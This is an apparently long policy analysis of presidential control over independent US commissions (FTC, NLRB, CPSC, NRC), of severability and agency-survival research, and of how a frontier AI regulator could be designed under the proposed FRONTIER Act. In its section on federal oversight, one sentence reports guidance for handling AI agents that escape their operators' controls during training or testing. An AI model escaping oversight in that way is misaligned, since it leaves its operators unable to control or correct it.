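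The government conceded to the full appeals court that an agency head has less discretion when Congress has prescribed staffing levels or spending, which suggests one remedy. Congress could have the Treasury pay a frontier AI regulator a fixed sum each year, without the regulator having to request it, and could require the regulator to test every new system above a stated size. The regulator's head could then neither refuse the money nor lawfully cancel the tests, but could still assign too few people to them or decide that a worrying result did not justify an order to stop training.

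## What has presidential control of commissions looked like since 2025?

Since 2025, President Trump has emptied commission seats much faster than he has filled them. He could dismiss members of the other party in a day, but he needed the Senate to confirm new members before he could redirect a commission or, in some cases, before it could act at all. Taking over a commission has therefore been slower than taking over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where a President only has to replace one Director.

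The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, reports in *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* that by mid-2026 the administration had fired or tried to fire 20 members with for-cause protection. The administration had also removed 16 Democrats from bodies that require partisan balance, and nearly 40% of those bodies had no Democrats left.

### Five commissions compared

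| Commission | Members dismissed | Quorum | Latest confirmed position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Two Democrats, March 2025 | Kept | Two Republicans, three seats vacant (16 November 2026) |
| National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) | Gwynne Wilcox, January 2025 | Lost January 2025, regained 7 January 2026 | Three Republicans, one Democrat, one seat vacant (19 November 2026) |
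| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Three Democrats, May 2025 | Lost August 2025, regained 8 September 2026 | Three Republicans, two seats vacant (13 November 2026) |
| Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) | One Democrat, 2025 | Not confirmed | Dismissal stands after the Supreme Court refused the case (30 June 2026); current membership not confirmed |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, June 2025 | Kept working after the dismissal | Four members left (June 2025); later balance not confirmed |

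Quorum rules largely determined what happened after the dismissals. At the FTC, a majority of the commissioners in office makes a quorum, however few there are. Two Republicans remained after a third, Melissa Holyoak, left in November 2025 to become a federal prosecutor. Mondaq's *And Then There Were Two…* predicted that the two would work much as the three had, because they belonged to the same party.

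In July 2026 the FTC's two commissioners disagreed about a $1.8 billion takeover of the chipmaker SkyWater by IonQ, a quantum computing company. The chair, Andrew Ferguson, wanted conditions to stop IonQ from shutting its rivals out of SkyWater's factories, but Mark Meador thought the evidence of harm was too weak. With the other three seats empty, Meador's vote was enough to block the chair Trump had chosen. The 1–1 split left the commission unable to act, and the deal closed on 1 August without conditions, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Two-Commissioner Deadlock’s Impact On Antitrust Policy*.

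The NLRB needs three members to decide a case, and Trump left it with two when he fired Wilcox. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) explains that the board could not issue final decisions for almost a year, though its regional offices kept investigating some complaints and running union elections.

That also delayed the return to rules that favoured employers. Employers had expected the board to make that change quickly, as Pierson-Scheinberg noted in *Top Five Labor Law Developments Of 2025*. The acting general counsel, whose office prosecutes complaints, withdrew his predecessor's guidance, which he could do without a quorum. But the board's earlier decisions stayed in force. By custom, the board overrules a precedent only with three votes, and Republicans did not have three until the Senate confirmed James Macy in August 2026.

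Two members of the CPSC found a way around its quorum rule, which normally requires three members but allows two for up to six months. In August 2025 the two remaining Republicans delegated nearly all the commission's authority to one of them, acting chair Peter Feldman. The other then resigned, and Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?* reports that Feldman remained the only commissioner for most of the next year. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced the return of a quorum on 8 September.

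The CPSC's defenders say it did more in this period. Brien Lorenze, then its executive director, told senators that monthly recalls had risen by 73% and warnings issued without a company's agreement by 159%, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations*. But former staff told Consumer Reports for *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* that they feared the agency was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. Both accounts could be right, because the number of recalls is weak evidence of whether the agency still has the experts to recognise an unfamiliar hazard.

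### Why party caps and fixed terms lost their force

The FTC Act limits each party to three of the five seats, but it does not require the President to fill the other two. This gap mattered less while commissioners had for-cause protection, because a new President inherited members from the other party and had to wait for them to resign or for their terms to end.

Suppose a President now inherits an FTC with three members from the other party and two from his own. He can dismiss the three on his first day, which leaves his party with a 2–0 majority, and then appoint one more member to make it 3–0. He never exceeds the cap on members from one party, and the FTC can operate throughout.

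On 9 November 2026, Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, to the seat once held by the Democrat Alvaro Bedoya. If the Senate confirms him, the commission will have three Republicans, no Democrats and two vacancies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026). Any further members would have to come from outside the Republican Party, but nothing now stops a President from leaving such seats empty, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

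Mufarrige's seven-year term would run until 2033, but it would not protect him from dismissal by the next President. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Ferguson and Meador both said they would accept dismissal by a future Democratic President, as Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*. Congress staggered the terms so that the commission's membership would change gradually. If each President dismisses the other party's members, the membership will instead change all at once after an election, much like the leadership of a cabinet department.

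A single-party commission also loses its usual source of dissent. Koenig (2026) wrote in *For Single-Party FTC, Easier Suits May Come With A Cost* that fewer dissents may help Ferguson pursue his agenda, but the FTC loses the moderating effect of having to win over both parties. Companies and courts also lose an early public account of a decision's possible flaws.

The NLRB is a partial exception. Trump renominated David Prouty, its only Democrat, and Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* reports that the Senate confirmed him on the same day as Macy. Prouty can still publish dissents that unions may use on appeal. But his position depends on the President's choice, and the three Republicans can outvote him.

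### Executive Order 14215

Trump began trying to direct the commissions' work before he fired the FTC's Democrats. On 18 February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14215, which declared that independent agencies were subject to presidential supervision and control.

Independent agencies had been exempt from White House review of their rules since 1993, but the order ended that exemption. They must now send each significant rule to OMB before publishing it, both as a proposal and in final form. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) mentions an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Outside that exception, a commission could vote unanimously for a rule and still have to wait for White House officials to clear it.

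In the same order, the President told OMB's director to adjust independent agencies' apportionments to suit presidential priorities. OMB could try to withhold money for one investigation or rule while the rest of the agency ran normally, although the order cannot override a statute that requires the spending. A commission is exposed to this unless Congress has exempted its money from apportionment, as it did for the Bureau.

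The order also made the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law binding on the agencies. This reaches further than the review of rules, because agencies also interpret statutes when they sue companies and decide cases. If the Attorney General concluded that a statute did not cover a practice, a commission would need permission to argue that it did. Much can depend on the interpretation of one phrase, as when the Bureau's acting director used the Justice Department's 2025 opinion on "combined earnings" to justify not requesting money.

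Under the last of these provisions, OMB's director sets performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the President on whether they meet them. In February 2025 the standards might have helped Trump establish a legal cause for dismissal, since "inefficiency" was one of the three causes listed in the FTC Act. After *Slaughter* he no longer needs a cause, so the standards are mainly a way for commissioners to learn what he expects.

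Two days after Trump signed the order, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Declaration of No Independence* (2025) that the order, if it stood, would effectively end the independence of agencies such as the FTC, the SEC and the NLRB. The warning was overstated at the time, because *Humphrey's* was still the law and a commissioner who refused to comply had good grounds to keep her job. Since *Slaughter*, the President can very probably replace any commissioner who refuses.

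There is less evidence about how the White House uses this control in particular cases. At the April 2026 hearing, Ferguson denied that White House officials had asked him to take up or drop cases. He said he had discussed policy with White House advisers, but would not comment on any conversations with Trump. His denial may well be accurate, since a President who chooses a chair for sharing his views may rarely need to give instructions.

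### The 2026 rule on policy staff

Commissioners depend on staff to investigate companies, draft rules and advise on what the law allows. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment policy, issued a final rule that makes some of these staff easier to fire. The rule implements Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees whose jobs influence policy. Trump created the category by executive order on 20 January 2025. It resembles Schedule F, which he introduced in 2020 and President Biden revoked.

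Most career employees have a right to notice before an agency fires them, and can appeal to the MSPB. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that employees in the new category lose these rights. OPM says that agencies must still hire them on merit and may not fire them for their politics or for reporting wrongdoing. But OPM has made the employing agencies, instead of the Office of Special Counsel, responsible for enforcing those prohibitions, so an employee who thinks her agency fired her for political reasons would have to complain to that same agency.

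The Schedule Policy/Career rule took effect on 9 March 2026 but did not itself move any positions into the schedule. Trump moved the first ones on 3 June by executive order. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, found that the order listed more than 4,800 positions, covering about 8,000 employees. OPM had first estimated 50,000. Bednar suspects that the administration started with senior posts to improve its chances in court and will add others later.

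The Partnership for Public Service found that 452 of the listed positions were at 13 independent boards and commissions. Across the government, the list included at least 529 legal positions and 342 in budgeting and finance. A commission's lawyer in one of these positions could lose her job for advising that an order was unlawful, and she could not appeal to the MSPB.

Trump's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026), argued that an elected President must be able to rely on the people who carry out his policies. It reported that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for serious underperformance. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, also complained that some employees "slow-walk" a President's policies (FedScoop, *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections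 under new OPM rule*).

Those figures are good evidence that the old procedures made dismissal too difficult, but they are weaker support for Schedule Policy/Career, because at-will status lets an agency fire someone without proving misconduct or poor performance. Congress could have sped up appeals and still required agencies to give a reason for firing someone.

Unions and advocacy groups have challenged the scheme in several lawsuits. They disagree with the administration about who is covered by a 1978 statute that denies appeal rights to people in positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant political appointees, who numbered about 4,000 in a workforce of 2.3 million. The administration thinks the phrase also covers career employees who do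 this kind of work.

The administration's reading fits the wording, which describes the position, not how someone was appointed to it. But its guidance stretches that wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, OPM and the 2020 order applied it to work as routine as viewing or circulating proposed regulations. On that reading, few senior staff at a regulator would keep their removal protection.

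The challengers also argue that employees who already had protection were entitled to notice and a hearing before losing it. Suing is harder because the President, not OPM, moved the positions. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review agency decisions, but the Congressional Research Service notes that courts do not treat the President as an agency under the Act.

No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful. But judges have considered a broader claim, that Article II lets the administration fire career employees whatever the civil-service statutes require. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected that claim in October (Wagner 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge allowed a former immigration judge to proceed with a challenge to such a dismissal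 (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Even if the administration loses these cases, Schedule Policy/Career could survive, because it relies mainly on powers that Congress gave the President.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Of the five bodies, the NRC most resembles a frontier AI regulator, because it licenses a technology that could cause a very large accident. Its commissioners have to judge technical evidence about rare, hard-to-predict events.

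Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on 13 June 2025. Hanson's term ran until 2029, and the law allowed his removal only for cause. The email to Hanson said only that his position was "terminated effective immediately", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson was the first NRC commissioner fired by a President since the agency began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

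The month before, Trump had signed several executive orders intended to quadruple US nuclear power production. In one, meant to reform the NRC, he faulted the agency for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades. The administration wanted new designs licensed faster, partly to supply electricity for AI. Behr (2025), in *White House fires NRC commissioner*, reported speculation that the White House was planning a much stronger role in regulating the safety of the new reactors.

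There is a reasonable case for faster licensing. If delay keeps a country from building a safe reactor, the country must get the electricity elsewhere or go without. Commissioners also have an incentive to be too cautious, because people blame a regulator for an accident but seldom for a plant that was never built. How much risk to accept for more electricity is partly a political choice, and voters have a claim to influence it through the President they elect.

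Critics reply that dismissing commissioners affects technical judgments as well as political ones. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert, said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025) that Hanson's removal undermined the independence and integrity of an agency that protects the country from nuclear disasters. A commissioner who doubts that a reactor's cooling system is adequate now knows that the White House wants approvals and can replace her, so she might approve the design without being told to.

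Some supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, warned that arbitrary dismissals create regulatory uncertainty and could delay new reactors. The Breakthrough Institute (2025) was also concerned for the industry and thought the dismissal raised serious questions about the administration's strategy. These objections are particularly awkward for the administration because they concern its own goal. Investors in a reactor need a licence that courts and later Presidents will respect, and a licence that looks like a political favour is easier to challenge.

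The administration could have pursued faster licensing without firing Hanson. An executive order to speed up licensing is public, so engineers can criticise its reasoning and Congress can respond. Hanson's dismissal email gave no reason that they could examine, such as a delayed licence or a misjudged design.

The NRC said it could continue its work without him, as it had before with fewer than five commissioners. By mid-2026 the administration had also placed political appointees at the agency who did not need Senate confirmation, which the Partnership for Public Service described as a first for the NRC. These appointees give the White House another way to influence the agency, even when the commission has no vacancy.

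Any effect on safety would take much longer to appear than an effect on licensing speed. The public can see how quickly the NRC approves a reactor, but a careless approval may look the same as a careful one until something goes wrong years later.

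## What survives when an agency's structure is struck down or its supporters lose power?

When the Supreme Court has struck down an agency's removal protection, the agency has kept its powers and most of its past decisions have stood. A company therefore gains little by proving that its regulator's structure was unlawful. The President gains much more, because he takes control of powers that Congress may have granted only because it expected him not to control them. Losing political support is a greater danger to an agency than losing in court. By one count, about three-fifths of the federal agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by the end of 1997.

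### Why courts remove the protection and keep the agency

A court that finds one provision of a statute unconstitutional has to decide whether the rest can stand without it, a question known as severability. When the Supreme Court struck down the accounting board members' protection from removal in *Free Enterprise Fund*, it asked whether Congress would have preferred no board at all to one whose members could be fired at any time. It saw no good reason to think so and left the board in place.

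In *Seila Law*, seven of the nine justices, including the four who thought the Director's protection was lawful, took the same approach to the Bureau.

This test compares only two outcomes, and Congress might have preferred a third. Suppose Congress would let an independent AI commission halt training runs, but would let a commission under the President's control only inspect systems and publish reports. If a court later strikes down the members' protection from removal, it will ask whether Congress would rather have had no commission. Congress probably would not, so the court keeps the commission with all its powers, and the President gains control over halting training runs, which Congress never meant him to have.

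Some evidence suggests that Congress would not have created the FTC without making it independent. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* quoted a 1941 history by Robert Cushman, who found that nobody had proposed creating the commission unless it was independent. Justice Gorsuch cited a 1955 study which concluded that Congress might not have passed many grants of power if it could not have given them to agencies at some distance from the President.

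In the footnote confining such evidence to severability, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that Sotomayor and Kagan had voted to sever the Bureau's protection in 2020, and that the dissenters were free to argue for a different approach in a later case. But their two positions are consistent, because a justice can think that an agency should survive losing its protection and that the broken bargain is a reason not to strike the protection down.

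Point of Order's *An Outline of Congress's Interest in the Slaughter Case* (2025), published before the ruling, argued that the Court should not strike down the removal limit first and only then ask whether the rest of the statute can stand. If a commission has a power that an independent body may not hold, a company harmed by that power can challenge its use. A court could then cancel the power and leave the removal limit in place. This would respect the bargain better, but a court would have to decide which of the FTC's powers under some eighty statutes to cancel, and the Court has shown no interest in doing so.

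Lower courts do not all follow the usual approach. Notice & Comment's *Slaughter Marked the End of Administrative Agencies' Independence*, by the lawyer Harvey Reiter, describes two Texas cases about the NLRB that came out differently in 2026. In May, Judge Pittman held that he could not sever the board's removal protections. In his view, the problem came from the combined protections of the board's members, its in-house judges, and the Merit Systems Protection Board members who rule on those judges' dismissals. He thought that choosing which layer to remove would be "reconstructing or legislating".

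On 27 July Judge Mazzant held that all three protections were unconstitutional but severable. He relied on a Supreme Court presumption in favour of severing a provision if the rest of the statute can still operate, and on a severability clause in the labour statute.

Judge Mazzant's decision is more likely to last than Judge Pittman's, which came a month before *Slaughter*. *Slaughter* has very probably made the board members' own protection invalid, so a court no longer has to choose freely among the layers of protection. But Reiter expects companies to argue more broadly that Congress would not have wanted a commission to keep its powers if it had known the members would lose their independence. In July, an energy company that wants to stop a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigation told a court that it was considering its next steps after *Slaughter*.

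Congress could reduce this risk with one sentence in an AI statute saying that the rest of the law should stand if a court strikes down any part of it.

### What happens to past rules and orders

The Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) is the leading case on whether an agency's past decisions survive. It concerned the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2008 the FHFA took control of both companies, and the Treasury promised each up to $100 billion in exchange for shares that paid a fixed dividend. In 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury changed the terms so that each company had to pay the Treasury any net worth above a small reserve every quarter.

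Shareholders sued to undo the change and recover the money. They argued, among other things, that it was unconstitutional for the FHFA to have a single Director whom the President could remove only for cause. The Court agreed, for the same reasons as in *Seila Law*, but it refused to cancel the agreement. Eight justices joined that part of the opinion.

Justice Alito, writing for the Court, reasoned that every head of the FHFA had taken office lawfully and so had authority to act. The unlawful clause limited the President's power to fire the Director but did not affect the Director's authority to run the agency. The shareholders had relied on cases in which officials used power they did not lawfully have, such as one about an SEC judge whose appointment was invalid.

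Under *Collins*, a challenger who wants to undo a past decision has to show that the protection caused harm. Alito gave two examples of when it clearly would:

- The President tried to fire the Director, but a court stopped him because he did not have cause.
- The President publicly criticised what the Director had done and said he would fire him if the statute did not stand in the way.

The shareholders claimed that a President who was free to replace a Director might have done so, or that a Director who feared dismissal might have treated the companies better. The government replied that the President had always been able to stop the payments through the Treasury Secretary, whom he could fire at will. The Court left the dispute to the lower courts.

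The justices disagreed about how far this reasoning goes. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional*, Justice Thomas doubted that an invalid removal clause necessarily makes an agency's action unlawful, while Justice Gorsuch disagreed with the majority on the remedy. Nielson (2021), in *Three Views of the Administrative State*, writes that the requirement to prove harm applies "at least" to cases about past actions. A company trying to stop an ongoing investigation may therefore be in a better position. In 2025, for example, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld orders that blocked the NLRB from investigating SpaceX and two other employers.

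Critics think the lower courts have made *Collins* too strict. *Illegitimacy Here and Now*, an article in a George Mason University law review, argues that the proof some courts demand "will almost never exist", so unlawful protections will stay in place. Presidents rarely announce that they would have fired an official if a statute had allowed it. The criticism has become less urgent since *Slaughter*, because Presidents can now challenge a protection by ignoring it. But it still applies to regulated companies, which may pay for years of litigation and win their constitutional argument without getting any remedy.

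A rule that voided every decision made under an invalid removal protection would cause more disruption. Under that rule, *Slaughter* would have put decades of FTC orders in doubt, including orders that no President had objected to.

An agency can also repair an old decision by ratifying it, which means that an official with undoubted authority reviews and adopts it. The Bureau did this with its demand for documents from the law firm in *Seila Law*, which it had issued under a protected Director. The government argued that an acting director whom the President could fire at will had later ratified the demand, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider this argument. In *Collins*, the Court added that it had never decided whether ratification was necessary.

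Ratification takes an agency little effort and weakens a challenger's best argument. The law firm could claim that a Director who answered to the President might not have demanded its documents, but that claim is hard to defend once an official who did answer to him has approved the demand.

### A fine on an AI developer

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission, protects its members from removal and lets it fine developers. By three votes to two, the commission fines a developer $50 million for releasing a system without a required safety test. The developer asks a court to cancel the fine because of the members' protection. The case would probably go as follows:

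1. The court hears the argument, as in *Seila Law*, because a fine is an obvious injury.
2. The developer wins on the constitutional point, because fining companies is executive work under *Slaughter*.
3. The court strikes out the protection and leaves the commission its powers, especially if the statute tells courts to do so.
4. The developer still owes the $50 million, unless it can prove that the protection affected the result. It might succeed if the President had tried to fire one of the three commissioners over the case and a court had stopped him. Without that commissioner the vote would have been two to two, and the fine would have failed.
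5. Even then, the developer may not have won for good. The commissioners, whom the President could now fire, might ratify the fine or vote for it again.

*Slaughter* makes the fourth step harder for the developer than it was for the shareholders in *Collins*. Before 2026, a President who disliked a commission's decision could say the law prevented him from firing its members. A President now has good reason to think he can fire commissioners whatever the statute requires, so if he leaves them in office, a court may infer that he accepted the fine.

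The developer might do better with an argument about the right to a jury than with one about removal. Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the Court had recently begun to consider, in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), whether agencies that decide cases themselves violate that right. If the developer won on that ground, it would not need to prove what the President would have done, and the commission would have to sue in an ordinary court to collect the fine.

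### Deciding in advance what happens

Congress can write a fallback clause that sets out what will happen if a court strikes down part of the statute, instead of leaving these questions to judges.

The best-known example comes from the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, the deficit-reduction law at issue in *Bowsher*. Congress had foreseen that the Supreme Court might not let the Comptroller General decide the spending cuts, so the Act included a fallback under which the cuts would take effect only if Congress voted for them in a resolution and the President signed it. As the Court later recalled in *Collins*, its decision in *Bowsher* applied the remedy Congress had prescribed.

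An AI statute could include a fallback that withdraws powers from the commission if a court holds that the President may fire its members at will. The commission could, for example, lose the power to halt training runs and be limited to publishing its findings and asking Congress to act. That would preserve the bargain Congress had made. Congress would also not have to override a veto to take the power back, the difficulty Gorsuch described.

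But the clause would give developers a much stronger reason to sue. Ordinarily, a developer that gets the removal protection struck down still faces the same regulator and probably the same fine. With the clause, its win would also free every developer from orders to stop training. A President who opposed regulation could get the same result by firing a commissioner and letting her sue.

Since *Slaughter*, a court would very probably strike down the removal protection as soon as someone challenged it, so making the power to halt training depend on that protection would be close to not granting the power. A fallback makes more sense for a safeguard with a real chance of surviving, such as removal protection for an inferior officer with narrow technical duties.

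The 1985 precedent may not cover every such clause either. That fallback replaced one way of making budget cuts with another. A court might object to a clause that stripped an agency of its powers whenever the President fired someone, because it would look more like a penalty for using a constitutional right.

### How long agencies last

Scholars long assumed that federal agencies almost never die. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of the 421 agencies he studied had ended. But he studied only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that Congress or the President created and abolished between those dates.

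Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the government's official manual to list the administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He excluded advisory commissions, multilateral bodies, and educational and research institutions, leaving 426 agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

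Lewis counted an agency as dead only if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that just changed its name or moved intact to a larger department counted as surviving. When all three changed, some of the staff and work could carry on elsewhere, so the 59% measures how many organisations disappeared rather than how much government work stopped.

He then estimated an agency's risk of ending in a given year if it had survived until then. His data had 6,550 entries, one for each agency in each year. Each entry recorded whether a different party controlled the House of Representatives than when the agency began, and whether a different party held the presidency. The party was different in 23% of the entries for the House and about 46% for the presidency. He also allowed for other possible causes, including unemployment, war, the agency's size and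 whether a statute had created it.

He found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency termination. People who fail to stop an agency's creation often try to abolish it when they gain power. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, for example, had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and a conservative farm organisation had consistently opposed it. After Eisenhower became President in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other agencies.

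In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of abolition for agencies created between 1946 and 1997 did not simply fall with age, contrary to an old rule of thumb. They argued that politicians abolish an agency only after they have had time to learn how it behaves. A new AI regulator might therefore be safer in its first year than a few years later, once developers and legislators had seen its decisions. Their model also predicted that abolition would be less common when the deficit was high, because closing an agency costs money.

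### Whether insulation helps an agency survive

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies insulated from the President lasted significantly longer than others. Such insulation does not obviously protect an agency from Congress, because a new majority that can abolish the agency can also repeal its fixed terms and partisan-balance requirement.

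His explanation is that Congress usually decides whether to abolish an agency, and is less likely to do so if it likes the agency's policies. Fixed terms, partisan balance and exemption from White House budget review all reduce the President's influence, so the agency's policies stay closer to what the typical member of Congress wants and change less when a new President takes office.

The result fits the theory, but it does not prove that insulation made the agencies last longer. Congress chooses which agencies to insulate, and it may choose the ones it cares about most. Those agencies might have lasted longer under any design, because they had strong supporters or did necessary work. Researchers can adjust for an agency's size or origin, but they cannot easily measure how determined its supporters were.

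The finding may also be a poor guide to agencies created after *Slaughter*. In Lewis's account, insulation helps agencies survive by limiting the President's influence, but the President can now fire most of the officials whom Congress had protected. If he changes a commission's policies, Congress may like the commission less and have less reason to keep it.

An agency can also survive without doing its job. The Bureau and the NLRB both survived 2025 by Lewis's definition, although the Bureau had nearly stopped bringing enforcement cases and the NLRB could not decide cases.

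### Two agencies that ended in 1995

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut government. In 1995, Congress ended the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the oldest independent regulatory commission, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised legislators on science and technology since 1972.

The ICC regulated railways and other transport. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman wanted to give it authority over waterways as well, because he thought a cabinet department would be too open to presidential interference. "Transportation should be no political football," he said. The commission's independence from the President did not stop Congress from abolishing it.

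Much of the commission's remaining work survived, however. Lewis notes that Congress created a Surface Transportation Board within the Department of Transportation to carry it out. Congress had to decide who would take over this work before it could close the commission, because railways and their customers still needed somebody to apply the laws still in force.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress and could not give orders to anyone. Congress closed it by refusing to fund it, and did not replace it. No company needed the OTA's approval to do business, so its closure left no licences to issue or disputes to settle. Legislators could do without its advice more easily than a railway could do without a decision on its application.

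A body that only studied AI systems and reported to Congress would resemble the Office of Technology Assessment. Its independence from the President would be fairly secure. But if it depended on yearly appropriations, a new majority in Congress could close it by leaving it out of one spending bill.

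## Should a frontier AI regulator be insulated from the President?

Congress has good reason to limit the President's power over the people who test frontier AI systems and report what they find. It has less reason to do so for officials who decide whether to halt a system, because that decision can affect national security and depends partly on how much risk the public will accept. As of December 2026 the United States has no frontier AI regulator, and the federal officials who oversee the technology all answer to the President.

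### Federal oversight in December 2026

The main federal body that tests frontier AI systems is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In September President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order changed no statute and imposed no obligations on companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) explains.

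CAISSI relies on developers to cooperate. In October, for example, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes how exposed the centre (CAISSI) is. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White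 House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The administration's main agreement with developers is also voluntary. On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an outside auditor, and form an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

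On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and must recommend within 120 days what role the government should play in overseeing AI. Its recommendations are therefore due around the start of February 2027.

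The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead this presidential task force on an industry that his commission polices.

### What the bills would provide

The proposal that went furthest towards independence was a 2023 outline by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. They wanted an independent oversight body to license developers of advanced AI systems, but left open who would lead it, who could dismiss its leaders and who would fund it. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead have put a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose secretary the President can fire at will and whose budget Congress votes on each year. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

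The most detailed bill of 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It covers developers that have trained a system using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive reports of safety incidents and license the outside organisations that assess the largest developers.

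The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. That line has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary and includes no protection from removal, so the Secretary could fire the Under Secretary at any time, and the President could fire the Secretary. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill also authorises no appropriation for the office and lets it charge very few fees. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the testing centre pay experts above the usual federal pay scale.

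The Secretary alone could suspend or restrict a system's development, release or internal use if he found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors' own account, sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier system on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, even if the Secretary declined to act.

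The bill's most independent enforcers are state attorneys general, whom no President can dismiss. Those who opt in could receive safety reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A President who wanted to help a developer could delay the states by having the Justice Department sue too.

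Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act usually use "independent" to mean independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could license an assessor only after finding that it had shown this independence, and would have to revoke the licence of any assessor that later lost it. Developers would still choose their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to relying on assessors that companies select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund them. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced systems itself, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X.

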